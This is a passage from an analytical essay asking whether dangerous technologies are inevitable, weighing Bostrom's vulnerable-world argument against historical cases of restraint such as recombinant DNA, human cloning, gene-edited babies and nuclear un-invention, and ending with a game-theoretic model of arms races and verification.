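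Cremer and Kemp also suspect that the determinism may be a preference presented as a fact. Researchers who study biological risks are often willing to stop dangerous experiments, but they find much less willingness to stop or delay artificial intelligence. They suggest this could be because advanced AI is central to the future these researchers hope for, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

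The charge overstates Bostrom's position. Cremer and Kemp cite his paper for the view that stopping dangerous developments is impossible, but he rejects only a halt to technology in general. Sandberg's chapter, though not a reply to them, contains a better answer to the wider charge. He says his pessimism about bans "does not assume technological autonomy". It assumes only that many separate people and organisations make the decisions, and that any large group includes some outliers.

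For example, if each of 100 laboratories has an independent 1 per cent chance of pursuing a discovery that the rest avoid, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. With 500 laboratories it is over 99 per cent. The outcome is then close to certain even though each laboratory chooses freely. In a related problem, which Bostrom and Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse", an action goes ahead if a single actor misjudges it, even if everyone means well.

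Sandberg then points out that the same arithmetic favours protective technologies. Just as a ban fails if one laboratory ignores it, a vaccine project can go ahead if only one funder likes it. This directly answers Cremer and Kemp's question about why differential development should be easier than a ban, at least for the half of differential development that involves speeding technologies up. Their objection about foresight also applies to bans, since a government has to know what to prohibit.

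The weak point in Sandberg's answer is its assumption that the laboratories decide independently. Laboratories buy from the same suppliers, apply to the same funders and obey the same laws. If one funder pays for all 500, its refusal to support the work affects all of them at once. The more laboratories that can do without shared money, equipment and approval, the closer the outcome is to certain.

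His answer also doesn't help with threats that have no protection, because there is nothing useful to speed up. For these, Cremer and Kemp are right that a ban should be properly compared with Bostrom's surveillance. A worldwide ban that held even against states that badly wanted the technology would be a form of the effective global governance Bostrom calls for, so the two sides disagree mainly over whether bans can work with governance as weak as it is now.

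A ban is also much less intrusive if people can recognise the danger in advance. A government that knows a type of virus experiment is dangerous can watch the laboratories able to do it and leave everyone else alone. But nobody could have banned easy nukes in 1932, because no physicist yet had reason to suspect that they were possible.

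## Would a different history have produced the same technologies?

Bostrom expects people to reach every important capability eventually, whichever research they favour along the way. If he is right, a world with different wars, rulers and funding agencies would still have ended up with much the same technologies, though perhaps in a different century. The writer Kevin Kelly, who also thinks technology follows a set path, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that only a rerun of history could prove it. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from societies that developed separately and from rival technologies that competed for the same job.

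### The tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay the water.

The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, in which players must unlock some inventions before others. Barnett and his co-authors say the real tree is "discovered, not forged". Like Heilbroner, they start from the facts that inventions have prerequisites and that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Barnett and his co-authors add that inventions tend to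 appear soon after their prerequisites. Their newest example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020.

Their other evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had lived apart from Europeans for over 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues list many things the Aztecs shared with the Spanish, including irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

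The three authors founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago thinks this undermines them, because people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything about it.

Someone can consistently believe that automation will happen anyway and want it sooner, as Barnett and his co-authors say they do. They and Drago both have commercial interests, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully. Drago co-founded an AI company and favours tools that assist workers over systems that replace them. But the job advertisement does show a limit to the claim that automation is inevitable, because if hiring engineers can bring it forward, its timing depends on what people choose to do.

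Prerequisites also leave a lot of freedom over the order of inventions. As Drago puts it, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Suppose a tech tree has two separate branches of ten inventions, and each invention depends only on the one before it in its branch. People could then make all twenty in 184,756 different orders, though economic incentives will rule out many of these.

The GPT-4 example is weaker than it looks, because the two-year gap starts only when the last prerequisite is in place, and some of the prerequisites resulted from choices. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the type of neural network GPT-4 is based on, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but Barnett and his co-authors would still have to show that the prerequisites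 were as inevitable as the model.

### Wheels without carts

Barnett and his co-authors include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently. But people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and, as far as archaeologists know, never built a cart or a potter's wheel. They could have used carts on the raised limestone roads that the Maya built, one of which ran almost perfectly straight for over sixty miles from the city of Cobá.

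Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Movable type is a similar case. Chinese printers had it about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed printing much less in China than in Europe because Chinese writing needs thousands of characters.

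Mesoamerica is good evidence against the idea that societies develop technologies in a fixed order. The Maya had writing, large cities and a very accurate calendar but no carts, whereas the people of Mesopotamia were using wheeled vehicles by about the time they learned to write. Mesoamerica is much weaker evidence against the idea that societies eventually develop the same technologies, because people in Mexico might have built carts by 1700 if the Spanish had not conquered them.

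Drago expects this answer and calls it unfalsifiable. If any missing technology can be explained by saying that it needed more time or wasn't important enough, no history could count against Barnett and his co-authors. This is a fair objection to a theory meant to predict what societies develop and in what order. Bostrom's claim that people will reach a black ball "at some point" is equally hard to refute, but it could still be true.

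Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is a more sympathetic critic, who accepts the label "technodeterminist" but thinks the stream is a misleading comparison. Some water is still in lakes and glaciers, sometimes miles above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a dangerous technology might do far less harm if it arrived after a defence against it.

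### Increasing returns

Even if people were always going to have cars, they might not have had petrol cars. Economists use the term path dependence when early events that could have gone otherwise have a lasting effect on which technology people use. The economist Brian Arthur argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that this happens under increasing returns, when a technology becomes more worthwhile to adopt as more people adopt it. Increasing returns are common because engineers improve machines by learning from their use.

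Arthur imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers choose between them one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each buyer values their favourite 10 points more than the other, and each sale makes a technology 1 point more valuable to later buyers.

At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. But once A is more than 10 sales ahead, even people who prefer B are better off with A, so everybody buys A and its lead only grows. B would have won if it had been the first to get more than 10 ahead. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and on average it takes about 120 sales for one of them to win.

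Being better liked improves a technology's chances but doesn't guarantee that it will win. If A's supporters prefer it by 20 points instead of 10, B needs a lead of more than 20 to win them over, and A's chance of winning rises to about two-thirds. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. If returns are constant or diminishing, the accidents average out, and history is only "the deliverer of the inevitable".

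In the same example, a subsidy of just over 1 point would bring B's natural supporters back when A is 11 sales ahead, but it would take more than 50 points when A is 60 ahead. This is why *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such a result. The example also gives a precise version of Hughes's advice to act while a system is young.

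The model starts with two existing technologies that anyone can buy, so it is about adoption rather than invention. In Arthur's example, steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power cars in the 1890s. Petrol got ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time. If steam had got ahead instead, people would still have had cars.

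### How light water won

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) used Arthur's theory to explain why light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power. Most power reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant to carry heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but it absorbs some of the neutrons, so they need enriched uranium. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, and Britain and France developed reactors with graphite moderators and gas coolant. Both types could run on natural uranium, which suited countries without enrichment plants. In the early 1950s nobody knew which type of reactor would produce the cheapest electricity.

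The United States Navy, by contrast, wanted a compact engine for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, chose light water. The country already had enrichment plants, which it had built to make bombs. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover and the manufacturer Westinghouse, who adapted a reactor they had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

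Light water therefore had a large head start before there was much of a civilian market. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes how it then became established commercially. A government demonstration programme brought manufacturers and electricity companies together around reactor designs that had worked in experiments. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete light-water plants at a fixed price, which reduced the uncertainty for buyers and won both firms their first full-scale commercial orders. They lost money on these plants but gained experience that their rivals lacked. By the time other types were ready to compete, light water was entrenched. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water in 1969, and more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors.

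Cowan reports that light-water reactors were widely thought inferior to the alternatives. This is hard to verify, because no rival received as much development, and a technology that wins under increasing returns will look better afterwards partly because it won. Whether light water was inferior matters to economists because they use "lock-in" to mean being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, as a critical survey on FindLaw explains. But showing that history could have gone differently only requires showing that another reactor type could have won. Heavy water is a plausible candidate, since Canada still gets its nuclear power from heavy-water reactors.

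The choice of reactor also affected how dangerous nuclear power was. Operators can refuel many heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which makes it easier to remove fuel when its plutonium is best suited to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada supplied. If the world had standardised on heavy-water reactors, more governments might have had a convenient source of plutonium, though fewer would have had a civilian excuse to enrich uranium.

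Nuclear power didn't depend on the Navy's choice, because all three reactor types produced electricity. Lock-in also doesn't seem to operate between different sources of energy. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market, because they eventually run into diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

### Replaying the tape

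The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could replay the tape of life, evolution would take a radically different course. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology, drawing on a large body of innovation research.

Clancy's case for contingency begins with the number of possible inventions. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article in the same newsletter, describes any technology as a combination of existing parts, and each successful combination as a part for further ones. The light bulb, for example, became a part of desk lamps and headlights. A hundred parts make only 4,950 pairs, but about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. Clancy argues that researchers explore these possibilities haphazardly, and that the few inventions to get an early lead, often by accident, tend to keep it.

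Clancy then gives reasons to expect some convergence. Useful combinations may be such a tiny part of the total that different searches end up finding the same ones. People can probably discover the regularities of nature by many routes. Inventors, unlike natural selection, can also look ahead. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that major paradigms will "tend to show up eventually".

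The second half of this conclusion is more speculative, as the word "suspects" implies, and long-run growth data can do little to support it. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) tests a combinatorial model against 2,000 years of world GDP, but GDP measures how much people produced, not which inventions they used.

Nuclear fission fits Clancy's view well. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the atoms without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but few physicists took her seriously, and nobody confirmed this until the winter of 1938–39. Fission is a property of uranium, so anyone who kept studying uranium and neutrons was likely to notice it eventually. But without the four-year delay, governments could have started work on bombs well before the Second World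 War.

Some histories might never produce a recipe for an unusually deadly virus. It would be one combination among a vast number, and researchers could learn a great deal of biology without coming across it. They would be much more likely to find it if they were looking for it.

### Looking into the urn

If people knew which lines of research led to which discoveries, they could choose which to pursue. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks they should try to find out. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he criticises Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random and then proposing to police the results. He would rather map the tech tree, identify the dangerous technologies (Bostrom's "black balls") and avoid developing them. He suggests starting with exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics would allow people to build in future.

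Ćirković compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to a driver's despair over a broken car with tens of thousands of parts. He says the driver should take it to a mechanic, who knows roughly which parts do what and which tend to fail. But a mechanic knows this from seeing many similar cars break down, and nobody has seen another civilization develop all the technologies available to it.

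Ćirković also considers the objection that the tree is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. But the example also weakens his case, because a map of future technology would have to rely on experts' judgement of what is possible. A detailed map of black balls would also be very useful to the people Bostrom is most worried about.

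Ćirković calls the map "orthogonal" to determinism, since it can show where it is safe to go without showing where people will go. Even so, the map helps clarify each side's assumptions. Barnett and his co-authors' argument requires many routes down the valley, or a barrier might stop the stream for good. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a problem often has only one efficient solution, because a capability with only one practical route is the easiest kind to block.

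Anyone who hopes to avoid a black ball has to assume that few lines of research lead to it, that people can recognise the danger before the discovery is made, and that the same research doesn't also lead to something people badly want. Easy nukes would fail the last two conditions, because the research leading to them would have been ordinary nuclear physics and nobody knew in advance what it would make possible.

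### Which kind of inevitability?

The evidence supports some kinds of inevitability much better than others:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prerequisites | A fixed order within a single branch | Very early arrival |
| Independent inventions and GPT-4 | Predictable timing once the prerequisites exist | The idea that one inventor is indispensable |
| Similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish | The arrival of very general capabilities, such as irrigation | The idea that each society's path is unique |
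| Mesoamerican wheels | Little | Fixed timing and a fixed order across branches |
| Light-water reactors | Little, since nuclear power already existed | A fixed form |
| Clancy's synthesis | The eventual arrival of major paradigms | Fixed timing, order and form |

Bostrom's argument requires only that dangerous technologies eventually be invented, so most of the evidence against determinism does not undermine it. But there is little evidence that another civilization would also have invented the technologies that matter most to his argument, such as nuclear weapons and gene synthesis. Comparing the Aztecs and the Spanish shows what separate societies had in common by 1519. Since then, the world has had a single, connected history of science, so there is no second case to compare.

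The convergent inventions were also things that people wanted. Nobody in Mexico or Spain was trying to prevent irrigation, for example. These cases are some evidence of what societies find when they are free to look, but very little evidence of what happens when people recognise a danger and try to avoid it.

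## Have societies ever left a feasible technology unbuilt?

Plenty of imaginable machines don't exist, usually because they wouldn't work or nobody would pay for them. Their absence says nothing about whether people can hold back from something they could have. A case of technological restraint that counts against Bostrom's pessimism has to meet four conditions:

- The technology was feasible, or would have been with a reasonable effort.
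- Someone with the means to pursue it wanted it.
- Cost or technical failure does not explain its absence.
- The abstention lasted. Twenty-five years, or about a generation, is an arbitrary but sensible minimum.

The first condition is hard to establish, because the best proof that people can build something is that somebody has built it, and by then restraint has failed. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from closely related technologies, such as the same procedure in animals.

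### Maas's survey

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He says that many of them need much more investigation, and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, he gives six explanations for long delays:

| Explanation | Maas's example |
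| --- | --- |
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, which weavers got in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving |
| Inventors and investors were unsure of the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local culture favoured something else | Early electric cars, which lost out to petrol cars that buyers thought more masculine |
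| A government decided against it | The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan |
| Politicians or officials fought each other | Delays to India's nuclear weapons programme |
| Earlier choices drew money and attention elsewhere | Neural networks, which AI researchers neglected for decades in favour of symbolic methods |

Of these cases, only the firearms ban looks like a society choosing to do without a technology, and even then Japanese gunsmiths went on making guns under licence. The English sawmills stayed unbuilt because of a misunderstanding, and other inventions went unbuilt because nobody had thought of them.

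Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found it very implausible that electric cars had failed because of ideas about masculinity, when batteries stored far too little energy. He pointed out that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people thought electric cars were feminine partly because they had a short range and didn't need cranking by hand. On either explanation, buyers preferred another car. Nobody was trying to prevent electric cars, and they have since come back.

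Maas also lists technologies that people planned and then dropped, including a Soviet forerunner of the internet, French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft. Many of them were dropped because of cost or bureaucratic rivalry. One entry, Project West Ford, was actually carried out. In 1963 the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites did the job better.

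Maas has a good reply to anyone who dismisses the whole list this way. When a government gives up a promising technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume that it would never have worked. Proposals that were never carried out also leave few records, so his survey probably undercounts them. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies on how technologies fall out of use, describes a similar "innovation bias" among scholars, who have studied the rise of technologies much more than their decline.

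The number 160 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous or objectionable technologies people seriously considered. Dropping 160 would mean restraint is normal if they considered 200, but rare if they considered 20,000.

### The recombinant DNA pause

The best-known case of scientists stopping their own work began in 1971 with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

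In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

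The pause lasted seven months, so it fails the fourth condition badly. It also had unusual advantages, since the field was small, its leading researchers had signed the letter, and most laboratories depended on public grants. Hardly anyone at the meeting wanted to give up the research, so Asilomar is poor evidence that scientists can abandon a line of research, though it is good evidence that they can delay one while they work out how to do it safely.

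### Cloned babies

Human reproductive cloning comes closest to meeting all four conditions. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against cloning human beings for signature in January 1998, Britain passed a ban in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it. China's criminal code has covered the implanting of cloned human embryos since 2021. The rules still have gaps. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning, although some states ban it.

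Some people did want to clone humans. A few fertility doctors said they would try, and in December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly shown that a human clone has been born.

The third condition is doubtful. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2017, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Trying this with women would probably cause many miscarriages and perhaps some badly ill children, so human cloning isn't ready by ordinary medical standards. But companies now clone dogs and horses for paying customers, and they learned how by practising. The bans are a large part of why human cloning remains so unsafe, because they stopped anyone from practising on humans.

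### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use it in a pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. That same month, American spending laws began barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

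The norm against heritable editing of human embryos held for less than three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime. In 2023 the organisers of a later summit in London said that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

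A single scientist was enough to break the norm, as Sandberg's arithmetic about outliers would suggest, but nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. Surviving one violation is a reasonable success for a norm against gene-editing babies. A norm against making a pathogen that could kill billions from one release would have to prevent even the first violation.

The norm may soon face a harder test, because until now embryo editing has also had a technical problem. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, explains that the older form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes one letter at a time, and two new studies have used it on human embryos in the laboratory with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a biologist who was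 not involved, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter". Major obstacles to doing it safely remain, and Hunt reports that 70 countries have laws against it.

Investors are interested in gene-edited babies despite the ban. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, the new company hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and says it may be time to reconsider the ban. If editing becomes safe and the ban holds for another generation, it will be a much better example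 of restraint than it is now.

### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners are a poor example of a feasible technology left unbuilt, though people often cite them as a technology that was given up. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971 after a campaign against its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere, but Britain and France built Concorde, and their airlines flew it from 1976 to 2003. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and only 14 entered airline service. The airlines retired it largely because it was too expensive.

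Concorde failed commercially partly because of politics, however. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles and left Concorde with a small market. Governments often restrain a technology this way, restricting it until it is unprofitable instead of forbidding it, and historians can then record it as a commercial failure. A strict reading of the third condition would exclude these cases. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban, so this restraint may not last.

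### Does restraint work only when little is at stake?

Barnett and colleagues, who compare humanity to a stream running downhill, can answer most of these cases. They say it's easy to restrain a technology when people have a substitute that is about as good and nearly as cheap. Americans could turn against nuclear power because they still had coal, gas and hydroelectric dams. They accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but note that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. They predict that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

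They support this with three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. But in each case the technology already existed, and Britain wanted its machinery to succeed at home. The examples show how hard it is to stop a useful technology from spreading once somebody has it. Preventing people from developing one could be easier, since there would not yet be anything to smuggle.

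Drago calls this unfalsifiable too, since Barnett and his co-authors can judge whether an advantage was decisive by whether people developed the technology. He also notices that they first say technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites are in place, but later limit this claim to technologies with a decisive advantage.

The charge is partly fair, because they don't say how fast counts as "quick" or how large an advantage must be to count as "overwhelming". Without those thresholds, a determined defender can explain away any case. But their explanation of cloning isn't merely an excuse, since anybody could have worked out in 1997 that a cloned baby would take twenty years to grow up.

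Drago's example of renewable energy raises a separate difficulty. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments and investors paid to develop one. If people can create substitutes, they can also make a technology easier to give up, by Barnett and his co-authors' rule.

Researchers could turn the claim into a testable prediction by having raters judge each technology's advantage without knowing what happened to it. They would first list proposals from old patents, grant applications and government plans, including those that came to nothing. This would also give a total number of proposals, which Maas's survey lacks. The raters would score each proposal for the size of its advantage, how soon that advantage would come, how good the substitutes were and how hard the engineering looked. The researchers would fix in advance what counted as developing the technology and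 how many years to allow. If Barnett and his co-authors are right, people should have developed nearly all the workable proposals with high scores. If people dropped several of these for moral or political reasons, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

It would be hard to find raters who don't know whether human clones exist, so the scores for famous cases would have to come from what people wrote at the time. The claim is easier to test on technologies that may or may not be built, such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, warned that immune systems might not recognise them and urged that nobody make them.

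AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a start on the scoring. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates what people have forgone in three cases:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power might have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, to some of the countries that rejected it.
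- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The estimators knew how each case had turned out, so these figures don't meet Drago's objection, but they do help identify which cases to examine. The benefits of geoengineering would come slowly and go to everybody, so whoever adopts it gains hardly any advantage. Challenge trials are a more serious problem for Barnett and his co-authors, because the benefit was enormous and would have arrived within months. They could answer that ordinary trials were a good substitute, since these produced a vaccine within a year, and that a way of testing vaccines isn't the kind of capability they mean. Raters working in early 2020 might have disagreed about both points, so it would have been useful to ask them.

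Even if the decisive-advantage claim is true, a recipe whose only use is to kill a great many people should be among the easier things to leave alone, because hardly anybody gains from it. It is less clear whether governments can hold back from weapons that their rivals may build.

### Can people un-invent a technology?

All these cases concern inventions that people avoided or gave up early. Bostrom's remark that we cannot un-invent suggests that restraint is useless once somebody has succeeded. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged this in the hardest case available, nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been un-invented.

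MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the history of how nuclear weapons spread and interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. After disarmament, weapons designers' judgement would be lost when they died, even though nuclear physics textbooks would survive.

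*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, summarises research on how hard nuclear weapons are to design and copy. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because there would be so little to do, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on it. Fifty years later, American designers insisted that their computer programs could not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few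 dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling.

Part of the Soviet delay in building a bomb came from producing plutonium in a country the war had ruined, so the Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain is a better example because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

The obvious objection is that rediscovery is easier than discovery. Anyone who tried to build a bomb again would know that it had worked before, which the first builders couldn't know. That knowledge is simple, public and almost impossible to lose, and it would make a government much more willing to pay for the search. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say their research doesn't rule out a crude device, made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

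Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild its nuclear weapons at any cost could probably do so. But he argues that the difficulty depends on how much of its weapons programme has been lost. A country that stops production but keeps its factories, institutions and experts can easily start again, whereas starting again is very hard once the experts have died and the records and factories are gone. He finds the early stages of such a decline in the United States in the 1990s, when senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, fewer people made careers in them and the laboratories lost expertise. The government noticed the decline and reversed it. Skills can therefore decay without anybody planning it, but a state that wants to keep them can usually see the decay in time.

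How much skill is lost also depends on how sophisticated the weapon is. In a 2010 paper quoted in FPIF's *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, Christopher Ford reported that some experts doubted whether people who had never built or tested a weapon could quickly and reliably reproduce current American designs. They meant advanced missile warheads, but a much cruder bomb would still destroy a city.

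Un-invention, the loss of the skills needed to make a technology, is best understood as lowering the yearly chance that the technology returns. Better instruments and software can weaken this effect by replacing skills that people once had to learn by hand. Un-invention works only for technologies that are hard to make, so it would not work for Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", which would require no skill and only very short instructions.

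## Does rivalry between states make dangerous technologies inevitable?

Human reproductive cloning has no obvious military use, so governments gave up little by banning it. Restraint is harder with weapons, because a government that holds back may find that its rival hasn't. Dafoe centres a theory on this problem, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism", to explain the long-run direction he sees in technical change.

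### How competition narrows the choices

The theory works much like natural selection. Societies differ in their tools and organisation, often for reasons of taste, religion or accident. Some of these differences make a society richer or better at fighting. Its neighbours then either copy what works or lose trade, territory and perhaps their independence. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the technology, including some whose people never liked it.

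Japan's restrictions on firearms fit this account well. They lasted while the Tokugawa shogunate kept most foreigners out and had no dangerous enemy. In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate fell fifteen years later, and by 1873 a new government was conscripting men into a modern army with rifles. Japan's rulers had made a real choice to restrict guns, but they could sustain it only until stronger competitors arrived.

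The mechanism requires strong competition, and the strength of competition varies. Since 1945, states have rarely conquered the whole of another state, so a country can fall behind for decades and survive. The technology must also give a real advantage. If it lets one economy outgrow another by 1 per cent a year, the gap takes a century to reach a factor of 2.7, which leaves plenty of time for a political response. Finally, other states must be able to see the results, since they can't copy a success they don't know about.

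Selection also works only on results that have already happened, so a technology that made countries stronger for twenty years and then destroyed them all would still spread during those twenty years.

### A game for two states

Suppose that two states can each build a dangerous weapon or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they are level again but poorer and in more danger. A state that abstains alone gets 0. The outcome then depends on what a state gets by building alone:

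| | The rival abstains | The rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state abstains | 3 | 0 |
| The state builds | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building whatever its rival does. Building earns it 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a state that is certain its rival will refrain still gains by building.

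In the stag hunt, a state does best by doing whatever its rival does, so mutual abstention and mutual building are both stable. If the chance that the rival abstains is *p*, abstaining gives an average payoff of 3*p* and building gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Abstaining is better when *p* is more than one half. Suppose that both states are in a stag hunt, but each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other would gain by building alone. Each then puts the chance that the other will abstain at 40 per cent at most, so both build out of fear, even though neither would gain by building alone.

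Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt. Suppose inspectors have a two-thirds chance of catching a secret builder early enough for the other state to catch up. Building alone then yields 4 one time in three and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 2. The honest state is also safer, because it usually gets 1 instead of 0, and abstaining is now its better choice as long as the chance that its rival will abstain too is above 25 per cent. With these payoffs, any inspection system that catches more than a third of cheats makes mutual abstention stable.

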